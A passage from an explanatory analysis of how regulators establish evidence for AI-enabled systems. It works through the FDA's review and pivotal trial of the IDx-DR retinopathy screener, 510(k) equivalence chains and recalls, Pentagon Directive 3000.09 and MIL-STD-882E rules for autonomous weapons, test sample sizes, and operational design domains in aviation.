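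The FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018. Retinal Physician reported at the time that it was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided most of the evidence. IDx paid for the trial and Michael Abràmoff founded the company, so the design had to keep IDx away from the results. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

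Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the camera after four hours of training. After the IDx-DR examination, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote without knowing what IDx-DR had found. The trial's organizers treated this grade as the truth. Partway through, they began to look for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed enough people with retinopathy.

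The trial had two main targets, which the company set with input from the FDA. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom IDx-DR detected, was to be at least 85 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared, was to be at least 82.5 percent. The results for the 819 patients with both a grade and an IDx-DR result were:

| | Disease according to the readers | No disease according to the readers |
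|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was therefore 173 out of 198, or 87.4 percent, and specificity was 556 out of 621, or 89.5 percent. Both exceeded their targets, which were 85 and 82.5 percent. But to succeed, the trial only had to show, allowing for chance, that sensitivity was at least 75 percent and specificity at least 77.5 percent. The lower confidence limits were 81.1 and 86.5 percent, so the trial gives good evidence that specificity is above its target, but the true sensitivity could be slightly below its target.

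Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the targets reflected the expected number of patients and the regulator's requirements. That does not explain why missing 15 percent of cases should be acceptable. The FDA's benefit-risk finding, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, comes closer to explaining this. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case that the first one missed, and patients should still see an eye specialist about other conditions. A needless referral leads only to an examination that doctors already recommend every year. Most of the missed cases were also less serious. IDx-DR identified 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

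The 819 patients in the table exclude 33 whose images were too poor for IDx-DR to analyse, ten of whom had the disease. The device's labelling instructs clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result. The table also excludes 40 patients who had no complete grade from the readers. If IDx-DR had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, which is below the target but above the 75 percent that the trial had to rule out.

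An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points mainly to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients. A weapon's target-recognition software could lose accuracy for similar reasons when testing moves from stored images to use by soldiers in the field.

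The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 173 of the 238 patients with a positive result, or 73 percent, had the disease. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease, IDx-DR would find about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 95 others, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. More than half of its positive results would then be wrong, because a larger share of the people tested would be healthy.

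The FDA reviewed the software as well as the trial results. Its reviewers rated the software a "major level of concern", according to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, and the company had to submit a hazard analysis, requirements, design specifications, records linking these documents and a list of known defects. In a smaller study of whether the operator or camera affected the result, three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each with two cameras, and IDx-DR gave the same result every time for 23 of the patients. The special controls for later devices of this type include clinical performance data, operator training and a protocol for deciding which changes could significantly affect safety. That protocol was a forerunner of today's predetermined change control plans.

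### Equivalence by inheritance

After the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the company could use it as a predicate for its own updates. In 2021 the FDA cleared a modified version as equivalent to the original. According to Innolitics, the company's submission stated that the modifications "do not affect clinical performance". In 2022 the agency cleared version 2.3 as equivalent to the 2021 version. The company tested the new version on images from the original trial and measured a sensitivity of 87.7 percent and specificity of 90.1 percent, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

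Reusing the images means that both versions are tested on the same eyes, so any difference in results must come from the software. But a test set becomes less informative each time developers learn something from it, and testing on images from 2017 does not measure how a new version performs with new patients or operators. The company did run a new trial when it changed the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study at eight primary care sites with a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina.

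This chain is short, and it starts with a trial. Many others are long and start with a device that no regulator reviewed, because a company may use a predicate from before 1976, when Congress passed the device law. Each device has to resemble only its own predicate, so small differences can accumulate until the newest device has little in common with the oldest. A company may even use a predicate that its maker stopped selling because it worked badly, as long as neither the FDA nor a court ordered it off the market.

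The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold it in the United States under a 510(k) clearance, without a clinical trial. It shed metal particles and often needed replacing within a few years, and DePuy recalled it in 2010. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced its claims of equivalence back through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the early metal-on-metal hips among them had gone out of use because too many failed.

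The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government, to examine the 510(k) process. The institute's committee reported in July 2011 that, with some exceptions, the process did not evaluate safety and effectiveness. Instead, it determined whether a new device was similar to an old one, and in most cases nobody had systematically assessed the old one either. The committee concluded that changes to the process could not make it an evaluation of safety as long as equivalence remained the legal standard. It recommended that the FDA put its limited resources into designing a replacement. The committee did not claim that 510(k) devices in general were dangerous, and it thought the available data were too poor to tell.

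The FDA rejected the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not think the 510(k) process should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. The agency has since changed the process in smaller ways. In 2018 it reported that almost a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and proposed encouraging companies to use newer ones. It also lets companies show that some well-understood types of device meet set performance criteria instead of comparing them directly with a predicate. Congress has kept substantial equivalence as the standard.

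There is a reasonable argument for continuing to clear devices by comparison with a predicate, a similar device already on the market. A slightly better blood-pressure cuff does not need a clinical trial, and years of use can reveal more about a predicate than a trial would. The argument depends on somebody having checked that the predicate has a good record, and on the new device being similar in the ways that affect safety. That similarity is hard to assess for neural networks. Two networks with the same intended use and architecture can still make different mistakes because they were trained on data from different patients.

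The special controls for retinal software reduce this problem by requiring clinical data even from a device with a predicate. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies that AEYE Health, a competitor, ran on its own retinopathy software in more than 1,200 patients. Other kinds of AI-enabled device can reach the market with much less clinical data.

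### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, investigated whether devices with less clinical evidence had more problems after clearance. In November 2024 they checked 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through a 510(k), against the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices by whether they had a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no reported clinical validation. A recall can mean removing a device from use or correcting it, for example with a software patch.

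They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3 percent of those studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the clinical specialty and the period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7).

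This association does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips clinical validation may also be careless in other ways. Whether the company was publicly traded was a stronger predictor of recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, and their adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large listed companies may also have more recalls because they sell whole scanners, which can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. The 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards were probably failures of this kind.

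The classification also has a weakness, because a company may have tested its device on patients without the FDA's summary mentioning it. Lee and colleagues list their reliance on public reports as a limitation. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher, disclosed that he had worked without payment with Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), which has an interest in the conclusion because it sells a device that went through a prospective trial.

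The study supports clinical testing of some kind more strongly than it supports prospective trials in particular. Among recalled devices, those with a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recalls each and those tested on existing data averaged 1.9, compared with 3.4 for devices with no reported validation. Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the FDA consider requiring prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Results like IDx-DR's are stronger evidence for prospective evaluation, because the device performed much worse in clinics than on the laboratory images.

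### Process evidence and outcome evidence

DO-178C gives aviation authorities evidence mainly about how engineers wrote and checked the software. The FDA also asks for evidence about the development process, though its standards are less detailed and leave more to the company. Under its stricter routes, it also asks for evidence of how the finished product performs on patients. An ordinary 510(k) can lack strong evidence of either kind because it relies on similarity to an earlier device that may never have had much evidence behind it.

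The two regimes differ partly because screening errors are common enough to measure. A trial with 198 diseased patients can distinguish a sensitivity of 87 percent from one of 75 percent. But even a good trial reveals little about rare cases. IDx-DR detected all 16 trial patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy. That result is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with missing about one such patient in six, by the same reasoning as for failure-free flight hours.

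Evidence of outcomes has a clear advantage over evidence of process for components that learn from data. The IDx-DR trial did not require anyone to interpret the weights in the device's neural networks, and it would have exposed a network that had learned the wrong pattern from its training images, at least if the resulting errors were common. A developer can follow every step of a process correctly and still miss such a flaw. Process evidence remains useful for faults that a trial is unlikely to trigger, such as a server that returns one patient's result to another under heavy load.

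A trial also needs a way to establish the right answer independently of the machine. The Wisconsin readers provided this for IDx-DR. On a test range, military testers can do the same for target recognition, since they know which vehicles are tanks and which are decoys. They have no comparable reference for whether an attack would be proportionate, because experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about that even with all the facts.

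## What military programmes must show before fielding

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires both process evidence and outcome evidence. A programme must check its hardware and software against their specifications and test the finished weapon in realistic conditions. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The testing rules apply to both kinds of weapon, but only some autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials.

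### Judgment, testing and confidence

The directive requires a design that will "allow" commanders and operators of these weapons to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard the United States defended before the expert group. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and "allow" refers to what people can do with the weapon, not what they have done. A separate rule requires whoever authorizes or operates the weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

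The system's controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed service must certify that its operators have had suitable training.

A programme could test all this in much the same way that the maker of a drug pump tests its alarm on nurses. Testers could mix false targets into the system's recommendations to trained operators and count how many the operators reject. This would reveal operators who approve everything by reflex, the kind the US government described in 2018. The directive calls for a demonstration before fielding but does not prescribe a method or a pass mark.

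Testing starts during development and continues with operational tests, in which military users try the weapon under conditions like those of war. Together with training and doctrine, it must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will

- work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures;
- finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator;
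- be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

Civil regulators face no close counterpart to an enemy that adapts. Retinal disease doesn't change to evade a screening device, but an army that has lost radars to a drone will build decoys, jam the drone's signals and park the next radar under a roof.

The directive also defines failure more broadly than DO-178C's software objectives, which flight software can meet even if its requirements are wrong. Under the directive, a weapon has failed if a decoy fools it, the enemy jams it, or its operator misunderstands the display. But programmes only have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission; the directive explicitly does not require the lowest possible level, because that would mean a weapon that never fires.

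### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
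| Human judgment | The design has the features people need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its doctrine and its training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
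| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The early review lets the officials object while the design is still cheap to change. At that stage they must also verify that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that isn't a target.

As with design assurance levels, the standard of testing rises with the severity of the consequences. But the directive has no graded list of objectives, so the three officials have to decide the standard case by case. Outsiders can't see how they decide. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The FDA, by contrast, published a summary of its evidence on IDx-DR.

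### Weapons that need no senior review

Four categories are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the field, again only against objects;
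- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles is in the second category, and its exemption is fairly easy to defend because the crew has seconds to react and little except missiles approaches a warship at that speed. The drone that searches ten square kilometres for radars is not exempt, because its commander chose a type of target, and under the directive a type does not count as a specific target group.

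The boundary between targets the operator selects and targets the software selects is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it isn't clear whether the operator or the software selected them.

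The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a service intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but waits for an operator's consent before it attacks. Similarly, a medical device maker that claims a narrower intended use may need less evidence. Doctors may then use the device outside its approved purpose, whereas the directive requires commanders to go back for approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exempt role.

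### The missing thresholds and the overdue revision

"Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" would mean more with numbers, but the directive contains no thresholds. It leaves them for researchers to work out, and has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Recent analyses of the directive don't mention any thresholds that the Pentagon has set since. Some may exist in classified or internal documents, but suppliers and citizens have no public number to compare with aviation's 10⁻⁹ or the 85 percent sensitivity target for IDx-DR.

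On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the Department of War's new name, still gave the January 2023 version in mid-August. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

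The memorandum shows which way a revision might go. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. Neither definition includes a number. The memorandum also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security to the White House for review, with publication only "where appropriate".

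In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill in mid-November.

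### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

For system safety, the directive refers programmes to MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 Pentagon standard that does set graded levels of safety work. Engineers begin with possible mishaps, which are events that unintentionally cause death, injury or damage. On a natural reading, these include destroying a clinic that the software mistook for an enemy radar, though destroying a real enemy radar is not a mishap.

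Each mishap gets one of four severities. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million, while a negligible one might cause a slight injury. For hardware, engineers combine the severity with a probability. The standard accepts that they can rarely estimate the probability that a software function will fail, the same difficulty that aviation regulators face. For software, they use its degree of control over the hazard instead. The two together give an index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding:

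| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, and nobody and nothing can step in to prevent the mishap ("autonomous") | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in ("semi-autonomous") | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards ("redundant fault tolerant") | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
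| Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap ("influential") | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. At index 2 it does not have to analyse the code, and at index 3 it does not have to analyse the detailed design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. If a programme skips work required at index 1, it must record a high risk, which a senior official must accept before anyone uses the system.

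"Semi-autonomous" means something different in MIL-STD-882E than in the directive. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches, ready to stop it, is autonomous under the directive but roughly semi-autonomous under MIL-STD-882E.

Suppose engineers build the radar recognizer into four products, and a mistake in any of them could kill people. A drone that attacks with no way of calling it off has an index of 1, and so does one that gives an operator time to abort. If the software only proposes an attack, which a person must then order, and there are other independent safeguards, the index is 2. If it only adds background information to a map, the index may be 3. More autonomy therefore requires more proof, but for the worst mishaps, adding a supervisor with an abort button does not reduce the proof the standard requires.

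It does assign a lower index when a person has to complete the command, which makes sense only if that person checks the command first. An operator who approves every proposal adds no safety, but the programme may still have done less analysis because the operator was there. Counting the false targets that operators reject would show whether the lower index was justified.

The method has a second weakness with software that learns from data. Index 1, the most demanding level of rigour, adds an analysis of the code, but this reveals little about a neural network, as in flight software. The more a weapon relies on learned components, the less this analysis adds, unless engineers interpret "code" to include the training data and the trained model.

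### Airworthiness and the test manual for AI

A military drone also needs permission to fly. The FAA doesn't certify most military aircraft, so the US armed services certify their own. They use MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 handbook of criteria for structures, engines, flight controls, software and much else. Each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft and shows that the aircraft meets them, or asks an official to accept the remaining risk. The services consider an aircraft airworthy if it can safely take off, fly and land in a particular configuration and within approved limits.

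Airworthiness approval is the closest military equivalent of a type certificate, but its scope is narrower than that of the lifecycle claim. An armed drone can fly perfectly and still attack the wrong vehicle. Airworthiness engineers examine whether a weapon separates cleanly from the wing, but they have no reason to measure how well the drone distinguishes a radar truck from a refrigerated lorry.

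In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. As with other weapons, testers find out whether a system is effective in the hands of typical users, whether the force can keep it working, and whether it survives enemy action. Each American programme's own requirements and test plan set the pass marks, so two programmes could hold similar recognizers to different error rates, as two makers of medical devices could under ISO 14971.

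### Three thousand trials

Testers can use the formula for failure-free testing of flight software to calculate how many vehicles they need for one such pass mark. Suppose a programme wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its recognizer mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for radars. With vehicles instead of flight hours, the formula gives −ln(0.05) / 0.001, or about 3,000 vehicles in a row without an error. If the recognizer makes one error, testers need about 4,700 vehicles in total to support the same claim.

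An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially low. A drone that looks at 500 civilian vehicles during a search would have a 39 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a radar. Radars are also rare. If the drone passed 10,000 civilian vehicles and ten real radars, it would report about ten false radars along with the real ones, so roughly half of its reports would be wrong. Clinics have the same problem when few of the patients they screen have the disease.

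The 3,000 trials have to be independent. A drone that films one lorry for two minutes may record 3,000 frames, but if the software gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the others right. Testers need different vehicles, places, angles and times of day, and they have to draw the trials from the conditions in which the software will be used. A programme that wanted to make the same claim separately for desert, forest, city and snow would need 12,000 trials.

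Few published military tests come near these numbers. The American system for intercepting long-range missiles is an extreme case, because every test is expensive. Its interceptor has to pick out a warhead from other objects in space. In more than two decades it has made about 20 intercept attempts, and a little over half succeeded. Even 20 successes in a row would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 14 percent. Live tests of cheaper weapons often number in the tens.

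Recognition software is easier to test, since engineers can run it on thousands of stored images in an afternoon. But programmes seldom publish how many images they used, and stored images may not represent the battlefield. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program trained to find a missile from one sensor's angled view. When his team gave it images from another sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about a quarter of the time, though its reported confidence stayed high. Its accuracy fell much more than IDx-DR's did between the laboratory and the clinic.

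The formula assumes that the vehicles in the test and in the war come from the same population, but an enemy who learns what the recognizer looks for can change that population on purpose. An error rate measured before the change then no longer applies. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the software, as the directive implies they should. These trials can show that the software resists particular tricks, but no number of them gives 95 percent confidence about tricks that nobody has thought of. A programme can reasonably claim a measured error rate for vehicles whose owners aren't trying to deceive the software, such as most civilian ones, and should make a weaker claim about the rest.

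### The British rules and the legal review

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It applies to all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, so it avoids arguments about which systems count as autonomous. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. JSP 936 sets no common error rate. Its safety requirements build on the safety case, an older British practice in which a programme must argue in writing, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. A safety case can still be poorly argued, but the programme has to explain why it considers its evidence sufficient, and reviewers can then challenge its reasons.

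Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its own policy requires similar legal reviews, and the directive makes them a condition of both senior approvals.

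In a legal review, lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. When they review a rifle, they can mostly ignore the problem of telling soldiers from civilians, because that is left to the user. An autonomous weapon does part of this work itself, so lawyers need to know how often it is wrong and in what conditions. Their review can be no more reliable than the tests that measure this. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but no treaty specifies how accurate that verification must be. Governments don't have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

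### The rules in practice

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. NPR described the review in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026). The auditors asked an official from each project about the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, which come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than the directive. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

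Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But a programme that does not plan for monitoring will struggle to pass a senior review that requires it. The office that helps teams understand the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

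Pentagon leaders want faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That is reasonable, since soldiers at a base without defences can die while testers are still gathering a sample of 3,000 vehicles. The FDA faces the same trade-off when patients wait for a useful device. But weighing the two risks properly requires an estimate of how often the weapon goes wrong, and a shorter test gives a poorer estimate.

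Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two officials setting it up wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers (quoted in MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Only combat is certain to test a weapon under the conditions of use, including a real enemy's countermeasures. But combat results come only after fielding, and investigators may never learn what the weapon hit.

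## Conditions of use fixed in advance

An error rate measured in a test holds only for conditions like those of the test. A recognizer that rarely makes mistakes over farmland may make many over a city, so whoever approves it has to specify where the approval applies. Civil regulators attach such conditions in both aviation and medicine, but aviation law binds the pilot to them, while American medical device law mainly binds the company that sells the device.

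### Speed limits and crosswinds in the flight manual

An airliner's maximum operating speed shows how a tested limit becomes a legal one. Under the US rules for large airplanes, engineers assume that something upsets the airplane at its design cruising speed, that it descends for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and that the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 times the force of gravity. The speed it would reach helps determine the design dive speed, which the structure must withstand. Test pilots dive the airplane to that speed, or slightly less, to check for flutter, a vibration that can tear off the wings or tail.

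Airline pilots get a lower speed limit, set far enough below the tested speed that they are very unlikely to exceed the tested speed by accident. On the Airbus A320 the limit is 350 knots, about 30 knots below the design dive speed. The manufacturer prints it in the limitations section of the flight manual, which the authority approves, and a pilot who ignores it breaks the law. An alarm sounds if the airplane exceeds the limit by more than about 6 knots, so the crew can always tell whether they are within it.

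The manufacturer must demonstrate landings in a crosswind of at least 20 to 25 knots, depending on the airplane. If the test pilots found the airplane easy enough to handle, the manual lists the strongest crosswind they met as a "demonstrated" value rather than a limit. Pilots may legally land in stronger crosswinds, though many airlines forbid it. The manual thus distinguishes untested conditions from those known to be dangerous. A military approval could usefully do the same, since a commander might accept the risk of untested conditions but refuse a known danger.

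### Automatic landing

An airliner lands itself by following two radio beams, one for the runway's centreline and one for the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground, and the autopilot uses this height to raise the nose close to the runway. Each part imposes a condition. The runway needs transmitters of a high enough standard, the airplane needs working backups for its autopilot, and the ground before the runway can't be too uneven, because a ditch or a slope would make the altimeter's readings misleading.

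FAA criteria published in 1999 limited the chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway to one in a million, and set the same limit for touching down beyond 2,700 feet. Manufacturers had to show that they met both limits in headwinds of at least 25 knots, crosswinds of at least 15 and tailwinds of at least 10. They simulate thousands of landings with varied winds, weights and beam errors, and check the simulation against real landings.

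Engineers can support a figure of one in a million here because they measure where each landing touches down, not just whether it succeeds. Suppose the touchdown points follow a bell curve centred on 1,450 feet, halfway between the limits. For no more than one landing in a million to miss on a given side, the limit on that side, 1,250 feet from the centre, must be at least 4.75 standard deviations away. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 1,250 / 4.75, or about 263 feet. But if a stronger tailwind than the tests covered moved the average 400 feet down the runway, the far limit would be only 3.2 standard deviations away. About one landing in 1,600 would then be too long, some 600 times as many.

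On a typical A320, the limits for an automatic landing in poor visibility are a 30-knot headwind, a 20-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. Pilots compare these limits with the wind the control tower reports. If the crosswind is above the limit, they can fly to another airport. They can also land by hand if they can see the runway, which is possible in considerably stronger wind.

Other conditions are harder to check from the cockpit. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when another airliner took off ahead of it and disturbed the centreline beam. The autopilot followed the disturbed beam as it would a normal one, and the 777 ran off the left side of the runway, crossed it again and stopped on the grass on the other side. No one was injured. Controllers keep aircraft away from the beam in poor visibility, but the weather that day was good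 enough that they did not have to.

### Operational design domains

EASA wants developers of machine learning for aircraft to define such conditions in more detail. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the operational domain describes the conditions in which the whole system should work, and the operational design domain (ODD) refines them for the part that learns from data. Aviation engineers have always recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers the existing practice not formal enough for AI.

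During development, engineers use the ODD to decide which data to collect for training and testing. In operation, they use it to monitor whether incoming data still resemble what the component was built for. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data. Even with such an ODD, the agency will at first accept supervised learning only in components below the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B.

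Writing a complete ODD is hard even on paper. Besides their refuelling network, de Cacqueray and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that recognizes military targets in infrared images from a drone. The system requirements list desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests as surroundings. The more detailed requirements list snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities, but omit desert. The data requirements repeat this second list, so developers could follow them exactly and never show the network a desert. A slip like this could easily survive in a real project because each list looks reasonable on its own.

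Data requirements that cover each condition separately can also miss combinations of conditions. The requirements in the example give each of the five surroundings a fifth of the images, and day, night and twilight a third each. Developers could satisfy both rules with snow scenes taken only by day. The network would then have no training on snow at night, although both "snow" and "night" are inside its operational design domain. Five surroundings and three times of day make 15 combinations, and adding four seasons makes 60, some of which will be rare or hard to photograph.

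*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into an operational design domain (ODD) and then into a neural network.

Some conditions are easier to monitor than others. A simple program can check whether the aircraft's height, the time of day or the camera's angle is within the approved range. Such a check would have caught the problem with the Air Force's experimental missile detector, which failed on images from an unfamiliar angle. Statistical methods can also flag images unlike the training data, though they miss some strange images and reject some ordinary ones. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, from the German Aerospace Center, reports a flight test of such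 monitoring. In a demonstration from the wider project, an aircraft broke off its landing because puppets representing people were on the landing pad.

A monitor's warning also has to reach someone or something that can act on it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper that extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. The aircraft would then need a safe action it could take without help. A September conference paper by EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators new to the subject can ask developers, including where the boundaries of the operational domain are, how the developer will detect drifting data, and "What should the system not be used for?"

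### The indication for IDx-DR

Medical labelling has long fixed conditions of use in advance. In its letter authorizing IDx-DR, the FDA (2018) stated the device's indication in two sentences, and almost every phrase sets a condition.

Only a health care provider may use the software, and only with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The software looks for one condition, retinopathy that is more than mild, in adults who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. *Adult* here means 22 or older, because the FDA counts anyone younger as a child when it regulates devices.

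The current *Indications for Use* from the maker, Digital Diagnostics, adds a longer list of exclusions. Clinics should not use the software on patients who are pregnant, have blurred vision or floaters, or have had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. The software does not detect glaucoma or any other eye disease, and clinics can't use it to find out whether someone has diabetes. Staff must not submit blurred photographs, scans of printed photographs or pictures from another camera.

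Most of these conditions are easy to check. A nurse can ask about pregnancy and eye surgery, look up a diabetes diagnosis and read the name on the camera. Exclusions that depend on an earlier diagnosis are less reliable, because a patient may have a blocked retinal vein that no doctor has found.

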